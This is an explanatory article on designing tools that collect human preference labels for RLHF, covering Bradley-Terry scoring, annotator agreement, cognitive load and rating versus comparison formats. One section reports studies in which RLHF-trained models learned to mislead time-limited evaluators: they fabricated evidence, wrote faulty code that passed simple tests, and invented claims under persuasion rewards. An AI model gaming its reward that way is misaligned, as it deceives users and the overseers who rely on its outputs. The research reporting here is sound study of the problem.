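# Interfaces for collecting human preference judgements on long text

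## What a preference-labelling tool collects and how the labels are used

A preference-labelling tool is a program that shows a person two or more answers written by a language model and records which one the person thinks is better. The person is called the annotator, and may be a paid contractor or a member of the public voting for free. Each answer is called a response, and the text it answers is the prompt. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator chooses between two responses to one prompt, and the tool stores the outcome as a preference label. AI companies and researchers use preference labels to train models towards the responses people prefer and to rank finished models against one another.

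The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Nathan Lambert credits it with the success of ChatGPT. The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, however, which Lambert notes is far easier than writing a good one. RLHF collects many such judgements and fits a formula to them.

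### From a click to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes the instructions that the AI company Anthropic gave its annotators. In one example, a user who has a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. One possible response cites a made-up statistic and recommends feeding the animals right next to each other. Another recommends a slow, controlled introduction and a safe space for each animal. If an annotator picks the second response, the tool stores a row consisting mainly of the prompt, the chosen text and the rejected text. The row doesn't record why the annotator made that choice, which could have been because of the false statistic, the tone or the length.

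Thousands of such rows train a reward model, which is usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any response. A click is a choice and a score is a number, so the training needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality score r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

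P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the slow-introduction response scores 1 point above the other, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that an annotator will prefer it. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Bai and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with their annotators' choices. The predictions matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements, and were slightly under-confident for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

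Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. For each row it computes a loss, a penalty that is large when the model gave the annotator's choice a low probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). With a gap of 1 in favour of the response the annotator chose, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had clicked on the other response, the loss would be 1.31. Training corrects the gap in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the click, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A mistaken click on this pair therefore produces a correction almost three times as large as a correct click does.

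Random slips mostly shrink the gaps. If one click in five on this pair were a coin toss, the share of annotators choosing the better response would fall from 73% to 68%, and the best-fitting gap would fall from 1 to about 0.78. A bias that annotators share is worse, because it doesn't average out. If they tend to prefer longer responses, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, lists length, formatting and the opening words of a response among the things that skew labels, and warns that such biases easily pass into the finished model.

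In the last stage of RLHF, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. No human reads these responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used labelled responses to about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which then scored responses to another 31,000 prompts. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward as the language model drifted from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model.

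Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same rows without a separate reward model. It replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current language model and its probability when training began. Training with this version of the loss above raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert names Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, among the models trained this way. DPO and reward-model training both need only the prompt, the chosen text and the rejected text, so anything else an annotator enters goes unused in training unless the developers find a separate use for it.

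### What four tools record

Anthropic's 2022 tool looks like a chat window. The annotator types a message on any subject, reads two responses, and picks one on a row of eight buttons that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The conversation continues from the chosen response, and a typical one contains about four comparisons. The row has no button for a tie, and the instructions told annotators to press a button near the middle if they found the responses equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then left out every comparison at the weakest strength. For the rest, they used only the choice between A and B and ignored the strength of the preference.

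The tool had two versions. In one, annotators picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful output and picked the *more harmful* response. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so the helpful conversations got better turn by turn while the harmful ones got worse. Bai and colleagues believe this mismatch made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that others continue the conversation from the better response. Later in the project, some contractors could also edit a response, and the tool stored the edited text as preferred to the original.

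The tool OpenAI built for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, has two kinds of page. A rating page shows one response at a time. The annotator gives it an overall score from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answers a list of yes/no questions, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction or gives harmful advice. A ranking page then shows all the responses to the prompt together, and the annotator sorts them from best to worst. The ratings and rankings of the same responses do not always agree.

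Ranking produces labels quickly. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one screen yields 6 to 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each response appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass (it memorised its training rows and predicted new ones badly). Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. The ranking page encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the training code dropped them, so they had no effect on the reward model.

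Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site as it was in early 2024. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The last option distinguishes equally poor responses from equally good ones, which Anthropic's row of buttons did not. Visitors who can't decide may continue the conversation, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The team chose comparisons over scores because it saw no way to hold a large, changing public to one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate one score per model, instead of one per response, from the votes and ranks the models by score.

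The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, to gather preferences in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Its comparisons are also blind, but users can react to single messages as well as vote on the whole conversation. In a long exchange, a model may give the best single answer and still lose the vote. The project publishes the conversations, votes and reactions as three datasets, and uses both votes and reactions to rank models. Users are unpaid and need no account, which makes it easy to take part but leaves the project with little information about who is voting.

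Most of this text is short. Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 79 tokens per response in Anthropic's data and 269 in Chatbot Arena's. A token is a word or part of a word, so these averages are roughly 60 and 200 English words. Evidence about labelling from these tools therefore applies mainly to responses that fit on one screen.

### Agreement, and the HH-RLHF dataset

Most prompts have no answer key, so researchers usually judge labels by checking annotators against one another. Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two people give the same label. It flatters the labels, because two people clicking at random between two options would already agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this. The most common one for two annotators, Cohen's kappa, is

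kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% raw agreement among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% in a second group who had not taken the screening test. With chance agreement at 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Their reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the labels from the annotators it was trained on, which is about the rate at which those annotators agreed with each other.

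Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can change a great deal depending on what counts as chance. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students relabel Chatbot Arena votes without seeing the models' names, checking facts with a search engine and spending 3 to 5 minutes on each comparison. On comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the students agreed 89.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.80 if chance means clicking left or right at random. But they preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89.4% and 86.9% of cases. Two people who picked the stronger model at those rates and otherwise guessed would agree about 79% of the time, which lowers kappa to about 0.51. For the public's votes and the first student, the same calculation gives a chance level of about 75%, slightly above their actual agreement of 72.8%. These calculations are rough, since the published figures may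 treat ties in different ways. Chiang and colleagues interpret their agreement rates as a sign of decent vote quality. The rates do support a ranking of models, which only requires that the better model usually wins, but they are weaker evidence that an individual vote is right.

The most important dataset for research on labelling is Anthropic's HH-RLHF (short for "helpful and harmless"), and several later studies of labelling methods treat its labels as correct. The Bai paper lists about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic deliberately let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by the quality of their writing in the chats, without checking their labels. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the original annotators about 63% of the time, which is a kappa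 of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two annotators labelling independently would agree 63% of the time if every pair in the dataset had a score gap of about 1.1. The figure could therefore come from close calls as well as from careless annotators. Bai and colleagues give some support to both explanations. They suspect that the 320 comparisons were an unusually hard sample, and they found that choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. They also report that annotators often preferred responses containing broken web links, an error that one click would have exposed. Either way, a later study that scores its annotators against HH-RLHF should expect low agreement. Someone who matches the reference label 65% of the time is doing about as well as the researchers who commissioned the data. Agreement between two people also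 doesn't show whether either would give the same label a week later.

### Where people still label in 2026

Models now supply many of these judgements. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) named this practice reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced them with a model's judgements for harmlessness. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs 1 dollar or more, sometimes above 10 dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as consistent but more biased, with errors that repeat throughout the data.

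Developers still use human labels where consistency is not enough. Lambert cites work that sends difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and notes that NVIDIA trains on a mixture of human and model labels. He reports that companies regard human data as a major technical advantage, though the proportions of human and model data behind the latest models are not public. People also vote on sites such as Arena, and some chat products have users pick the better of two responses. Outside preference labelling, developers pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The comparisons left for annotators are therefore likely to be harder, and each one costs enough that a badly designed screen can waste a significant amount of money. Lambert puts a small data contract at about 500,000 dollars.

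Even so, he calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to the screen affect the person using it. For example, he says users may judge a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Secrecy makes these effects harder to study. By his account, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The published agreement figures don't show the effect of the screen either, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Chatbot Arena used different annotators, prompts and models as well as different buttons. Measuring that effect would take an experiment that keeps the responses fixed and changes only how annotators see them.

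## What the annotator has to do when comparing two long texts

Recording a preference takes one click, but choosing carefully between two long responses takes a lot of reading and remembering. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) break the work into steps in *DxHF*. The annotator has to understand the conversation so far, read both responses, find which parts of them correspond, decide which response is better at each difference, and combine those decisions into one choice.

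### Two answers of eight sentences

Suppose a user writes that they cooked rice last night and asks whether they can eat it today. Responses A and B are each eight sentences long. A says in its second sentence to throw the rice away if it was left out overnight. B says in its sixth sentence that leaving it on the counter overnight does no harm. Only B gives advice on reheating.

To understand the prompt, the annotator has to notice that the user never said where the rice was kept overnight. The annotator then has to read sixteen sentences. The two sentences about the counter contradict each other, but they are separated by eleven others when A is read before B. To judge between them, the annotator has to know that some bacterial spores survive cooking and multiply at room temperature, which neither response mentions. An annotator who doesn't know this must look it up or guess. Finally, the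 annotator has to give B's dangerous error more weight than its useful paragraph on reheating.

If responses A and B have eight sentences each, any sentence in A could correspond to any sentence in B, which makes 64 possible cross-references. Doubling both responses to sixteen sentences doubles the reading but quadruples the cross-references, to 256. Nobody checks them all, because most pairs of sentences are obviously unrelated. Omissions are harder to check. Suppose B gives advice on reheating and A doesn't. An annotator who read A first wasn't looking for that advice, so to be sure it's missing, they must either remember A well enough or read it again.

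Annotators may skim, forget what they read, or fail to compare every piece. Shi and colleagues expect these errors, so they replace paragraphs with lists of claims.

### Mental effort

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on memory and attention. According to the psychologist John Sweller, the main limit is working memory, which holds the small amount a person can think about at once. Knowledge in long-term memory reduces the load. A food inspector recognises the rice problem as one familiar pattern, while a novice has to keep the storage time, the temperature and the bacteria in mind as separate facts.

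In *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing*, Gijsen, van Daal and colleagues (2021) used pupil size to study the mental load of comparing texts, since pupils widen during mental effort. Twenty-three Flemish secondary-school teachers each compared ten pairs of student essays, none longer than a page, while an eye tracker recorded their eyes. The recordings of 16 teachers were usable. The team counted a choice as accurate if the teacher picked the essay with the higher quality score from earlier assessments.

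When teachers chose accurately, their effort fell slightly as the quality gap between the essays widened. Their effort was higher when they chose inaccurately, whatever the gap. These differences were small, but they don't fit the idea that wrong choices come from a lack of effort.

The paper gives 120 accurate choices as 63%, although 120 would be 75% of the 160 comparisons that 16 teachers made. Either would be a decent result, because the average gap between two essays was 0.73 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, at which the formula predicts that about 67% of judges will pick the better one.

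Teachers with more years in the job had smaller eye pupils, and this effect was much larger than that of the quality gap. Gijsen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts find comparing easier. Age could also explain it, because pupils shrink as people get older and the statistical model did not include the teachers' ages.

### Stopping when the answer seems good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys in 1991, arguing that people are more likely to satisfice when a question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it and when they have little motivation. Comparing two long responses on an unfamiliar subject meets the first two conditions. A fixed payment per comparison also reduces the motivation to read carefully,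 because annotators earn less per hour the longer they spend on each one.

The closest evidence on how people compare long texts comes from school assessment. In comparative judgement, examiners see pairs of essays and pick the better one, and a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns the choices into scores. Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, interviewed 15 examiners of English essays after each had judged 100 pairs. One said they could sometimes decide after the first paragraph or two, and that they needed to read very few scripts to the end. This examiner worried about going too fast and spent a few more minutes rechecking some pairs, but reached the same verdicts. Others reread essays several times or resorted to a marking scale.

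These examiners' instructions told them that a gut reaction was fine. Stopping early also makes sense for student writing, because a student's grammar and vocabulary on page one are a fair guide to page three. Factual accuracy early in a text is not a fair guide to accuracy later on. B's dangerous sentence about the rice was its sixth, and the first five could all have been correct.

Judging times leave little room for checking. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) timed examiners at 3.65 minutes per pair. They don't give the length of the essays, but Benton and Gallacher used essays from an earlier English exam of the same type that averaged about 500 words. Reading two essays of that length in 3.65 minutes means reading about 270 words a minute, which is close to normal reading speed and leaves almost no time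 for rereading. *How long does it take to assess one class's essays*, a help page from No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, gives a time of 20 to 30 seconds per judgement. Unless the essays are very short, teachers working at that pace are skimming. By contrast, researchers have measured 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, for one comparison of long model answers.

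The time an annotator needs also varies between texts. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), five annotators judged 300 replies from AI agents from the requester's point of view. They failed replies that had undefined terms, unclear references or missing background. The median reading time was 50 seconds for replies that the majority passed and 85 seconds for those it failed. The annotators judged one reply at a time rather than comparing pairs, and the failed replies may have been longer. Still, a time allowance based on the typical item may be too short for the items with the most problems.

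Annotators who run out of time or patience can still submit a preference, and they can easily base it on the length and formatting of the responses.

### Fatigue over a session

Annotators usually have to make more than one comparison. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators judged an average of 90 pieces of writing feedback each, at a median of 82 seconds per piece, or roughly two hours per annotator. At the examiners' pace of 3.65 minutes per comparison, 90 comparisons would take about five and a half hours.

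Some of the examiners whom Walland interviewed found the work tedious. One complained of seeing the same essays repeatedly, especially towards the end. This was partly because each essay appeared in 20 pairs, and a tool that shows new responses every time would avoid it. The examiners also ranked packs of ten essays, and one began to lose track of where to place them from about the seventh. This complaint applies more directly to preference labelling, since the ranking page used for InstructGPT held up to nine responses.

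None of this shows how much fatigue changes the labels. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) designed a system that assigns items to annotators according to their mood and tiredness, and reported fewer labelling errors. But Mortágua simulated the annotators and assumed that fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%. Developers could estimate the effect on real annotators by giving them the same pairs early and late in a session.

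### Is comparing easier than rating?

Toolmakers often justify pairwise comparison by saying that people are better at comparing things than at scoring them one by one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone made this argument in 1927. It is plausible for two short sentences, but with long texts the annotator has to read twice as much for each judgement and check passages in one text against the other.

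Walland and Benton ran the most direct test on long text. They divided 450 exam essays into three sets of 150 with the same spread of marks, one set for each new method. In one method, examiners chose between two essays. In another, they gave a single essay two broad ratings, one for content and organisation and one for technical accuracy. In the third, they ranked ten essays. For comparison, Walland and Benton used the detailed marks and marking times from real exams.

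| Task | Minutes per task | Judgements per essay | Reliability | Hours for 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two essays | 3.65 | 4 | 0.38 | 122 |
| Choose between two essays | 3.65 | 10 | 0.75 | 304 |
| Rate one essay broadly | 3.13 | 1 | 0.63 | 52 |
| Rate one essay broadly | 3.13 | 3 | 0.84 | 157 |
| Mark one essay in detail | 8.92 | 1 | not measured | 149 |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays and not from error. Three broad ratings per essay gave more reliable scores than ten comparisons, in about half the time. The two reliability figures come from different formulas, so they aren't strictly comparable. Ratings also did better on a second measure that avoids this problem, the correlation with the same students' marks on a similar essay. Three ratings gave a correlation of 0.71, and it took ten comparisons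 to match that. However, each set contained different essays, and the differences between the new methods on this measure were not statistically significant.

Rating seems quicker for someone who wants a score for every text, but preference labelling usually aims to find out which of two particular responses is better. For that purpose, comparing is faster even with long texts: one comparison takes 3.65 minutes, while two broad ratings would take 6.26 and might end in a tie. This may be partly because the instructions let examiners compare by instinct but required them to match each rating to a written description.

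The quality of the judgements is harder to assess, because comparative judgement gets its good results by pooling many choices. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets, most of them from education, and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also found that the standard reliability statistic overstates reliability. Its median was 0.91, but when they split the judges into two random groups and correlated the groups' scores, the median correlation was 0.79. The second figure is somewhat too low, because each group supplies only half the data. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, scored the same essays by comparison and by repeated marking, and concluded that the number of judgements could explain any advantage of comparing.

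A preference dataset with one label per pair has no such pool of judgements for each comparison. The closest case in the table is the row with four judgements per essay, where reliability was only 0.38. A reward model averages over thousands of labels, but those labels are for different prompts.

Most examiners found comparing essays easier to use than their normal marking, and about half found it less mentally demanding. But their normal marking involved a long, detailed scheme, which is much more work than scoring a response from 1 to 7. Some said comparing became more demanding when two essays were close in quality, and one found it more tiring to keep many aspects of two texts in mind at once. The examiners were all judging writing, their area of expertise, and did not have to verify facts.

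### Answers that nobody has time to check

Checking the facts in a response costs far more than reading it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a method for training models to make fewer false claims in long answers, but includes no human validation because of the expense. The paper estimates that verifying one response costs 4 dollars. Lambert estimates that a preference label may cost as little as 1 dollar, and fully checking both responses in a comparison would add about 8 dollars.

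Annotators who don't check the texts for accuracy can only label which one looks right, and RLHF then trains the model to produce more responses that look right. Some of those responses will be accurate, but the model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and the annotators may not be able to tell.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge answers about a long passage in limited time, using two models that are small by today's standards. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, and a person reading at normal speed would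 get through only about a fifth of that in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

After RLHF, the evaluators approved the model's answers more often, although its accuracy had hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. With a second reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, it rose from 47% to 70%. The trained model had become better at inventing evidence, picking quotations that seemed to support its answers and keeping its argument consistent. The evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they weren't simply trying less.

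In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 30% of the wrong programs the model wrote before RLHF and 48% of those it wrote afterward. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who rely on a few simple ones. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, and were harder to read.

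Giving annotators more time might not have solved the problem. The first reward model in the reading task learned from people who judged without a time limit, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on how the misleading answers arose. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they describe bugs in the code that they consider serious enough to explain much of the result. In the programming task, for example, the software cut off about 35% of the prompts before the model received them. It also limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suspect rewarded dense, unreadable code. They reran one experiment with a newer model and a more realistic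 setup, and report that true accuracy rose above 70% and the model no longer gained reward by being convincingly wrong.

The critique does not change the finding that evaluators with three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers this training produced, whatever caused the model to write them. It weakens the support for the claim that a normal RLHF setup produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues say they do not dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

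*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with a purer form of that incentive. The models were rewarded only for changing the belief of a "receiver", so an invented fact that worked earned as much as a true one. Against a stubborn receiver, the belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. In a test based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Preference labelling is a milder case, because annotators do reject the false claims they notice.

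## Choosing the question and the answer options

A tool can collect judgements as pairwise comparisons, scores, full rankings or verdicts on separate qualities. The format determines what each stored row contains and which training loss can use it.

| Format | What it records | Work for the annotator | Training loss it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one response | A score, such as 1 to 7 | Reads one text, but a pair needs two ratings | Squared error on the score |
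| Choose between two | Which is better | Reads two texts, decides once | Bradley-Terry or DPO |
| Rank K responses | The full order | Reads K texts and sorts them | Bradley-Terry on K(K − 1)/2 pairs |
| Pick the best and worst of K | The top and the bottom | Reads K texts, decides twice | Bradley-Terry on 2K − 3 pairs |
| Choose and state a strength | Which is better, and by how much | Reads two texts, makes a finer decision | Bradley-Terry with a weight or margin |
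| Choose, with ties allowed | Which is better, or neither | Reads two texts, can decline to choose | Bradley-Terry with a half-and-half target |
| Rate separate qualities | One score per quality | Reads one text, decides several times | Squared error on each score |

Picking the best and worst of four responses settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. With nine responses, it settles 15 of 36. Annotators do less sorting but still have to read every response, so this method helps least when the texts are long.

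A rating fits a regression loss, which penalises the reward model for missing the annotator's score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used

loss = (σ(f) − a)²

where f is the model's raw output for one response and a is the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Scores learned this way have a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every response below a chosen standard. Bradley-Terry scores can only say how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

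Preferences can be derived from ratings only if people who rate two responses tend to pick the same winner as people who compare them. In that case, it would be convenient to collect ratings and count A as the winner if it scores 6 and B scores 4.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. The responses averaged only about 50 words. Thirteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen workers compared the two responses in each pair and could answer "equally good/bad", an option marked "use sparingly". Four people judged each item, and the team combined three of their answers into one label.

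The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. The paper's text puts the human figure at 58%, but its tables show that 58% belongs to the same test with GPT-3.5 as the annotator. The human results break down like this:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the ratings gave a tie | 27.5% |
| Only the comparison gave a tie | 17.5% |
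| The formats favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

Three quarters of the disagreement comes from pairs that tied in one format but not the other. Ratings tie easily because two decent responses often get the same number, and about 80% of the responses scored above 4. The two formats produced opposite preferences for 14.2% of all pairs, but that is still about a third of the pairs that had a winner in both formats.

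Different people did the rating and the comparing, so it's hard to know how much of this the format caused. Within the comparison task, a fourth annotator matched the combined label of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two labels was a tie. In the rating task, a fourth annotator's score differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points. The two responses in the reversed pairs were only 1.28 points apart on average, so ordinary disagreement between raters could have flipped many of them. The study needed a control in which two separate groups used the same format on the same pairs. Without one, 59.4% is an upper limit on the effect of the format, and the actual effect is probably well below that.

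The format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5 labels because they had too few human labels. For each of 553 new prompts, they took the one of 64 Alpaca responses that each reward model scored highest. People then judged these against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

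When people compared the responses, a randomly picked Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2% and the comparison-trained one to 45.1%. When people rated the responses separately, the gains were 5 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one.

Each format favoured the model trained on it, but unevenly. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points under comparison, while the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points under rating, a gap far too small to be meaningful with 553 prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different reward model, the leads were 3.4 and 5.7 points respectively, although GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels. The pattern remained when the team converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, which suggests that it comes from the labels. A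 team that trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons may therefore overestimate its progress.

### Why the question can change the preference

Psychologists found reversals like these long before language models existed. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and the second a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic and others later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, based on what the question draws their attention to, rather than reporting one they already had.

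One of Bansal's examples seems to show the same thing. The prompt was for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke several of them. Two of the three annotators who compared the responses preferred the longer one, and one called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". The annotators who rated the longer response listed the rules it broke and gave it an average of about 2, while the shorter response averaged 4. Scoring a response by itself seems to have made them focus on the rules. It would be rash to generalise, though, because the paper's abstract describes a case of the opposite, where annotators rewarded density when rating and accuracy when comparing.

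Whatever the answer format, people's judgements can also depend on whether they see one option or two. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one (24 dollars against 20), while people who saw both offered more for the larger one (27 against 19). Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another number, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Researchers call judging one option alone separate evaluation and judging two side by side joint evaluation.

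Many qualities of a long response, most clearly omissions, are hard to judge without another response to compare it with. An annotator who sees only the rice answer without reheating advice may never think about reheating, but seeing the other answer would remind them. Showing both responses therefore helps, though it can also exaggerate differences that wouldn't matter to most chatbot users, who see only one response. For some purposes, rating each response separately better measures what the developer wants to know.

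In a further test, Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate both responses on one screen, using the same 1-to-7 scale as before, and compared the winners with those from the separate ratings. The results differed for 58% of 500 pairs. The answer format can't explain the mismatch because it was the same in both cases. The mismatch could come from seeing the responses together or from noise between annotators, which this test didn't control for either.

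### A dataset where the two formats mostly agree

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators hired through the data company Scale AI saw a prompt with two responses. They rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote down why. They could choose "neither response is valid" but could not choose a tie. Three to five people labelled each pair.

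The preferences had a linear correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. When the scores were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing responses distinguishes them more finely than rating them on a five-point scale.

HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.90 and Bansal's 59.4% disagreement measure different things. A correlation depends heavily on pairs with large gaps, where the winner is clear in any format, while Bansal's measure counts every pair tied in only one format as a full disagreement. The HelpSteer2 percentages allow a rough comparison of these ties. They imply that about 12% of all pairs were tied in the ratings but not the preferences, and about 7% in the preferences but not the ratings, compared with 27.5% and 17.5% in Bansal's data. The formats did agree more in HelpSteer2,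 but by less than the 0.90 and 59.4% figures suggest.

The study's design explains at least part of the remaining difference. The same person gave the ratings and the preference, with both responses on the screen, and someone who has just scored A above B will be reluctant to prefer B. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. Bansal's responses all came from one model, so many pairs were probably close in quality. The HelpSteer2 annotators had detailed guidelines that prioritized, in order, following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity.

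Those guidelines also make the 45.5% figure harder to interpret, because they required annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied. Some of the consistent preferences between equally helpful responses may therefore come from annotators following this rule rather than noticing a finer difference in quality.

Neither study settles how much the format itself changes a label. Differences between people can inflate the effect in Bansal's design, while people's wish to be consistent can hide it in Wang's. A better experiment would have the same people rate and compare the same pairs some weeks apart, in random order, and repeat each format once to measure how often people change their minds.

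### Ties and strength of preference

Developers leave out the tie button so that annotators can't use it to avoid a hard decision, which is the reason Wang and colleagues gave. Yet 22% of their pairs ended with an average preference of zero, mostly because annotators disagreed about which response was slightly better, and the team removed those pairs from training. When three or more people judge each pair, forced choices between tied responses show up as disagreement. If only one person judges it, the label looks as definite as any other but may be little better than random.

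A tie can be useful for training if the tool records it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, write the Bradley-Terry loss so that a tie counts as half a vote for each response:

loss = −½ log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − ½ log σ(r(B) − r(A))

If a tie is counted as half a win for each response, the reward model's cross-entropy loss on that pair is smallest, at 0.69, when it scores the two responses equally, and rises to 0.81 when the scores are one point apart. Training on ties therefore pulls the scores together. Dropping ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, discards the information that an annotator found the responses equal. "Can't tell" needs a separate button, because an annotator who doesn't understand either response has not judged them equal.

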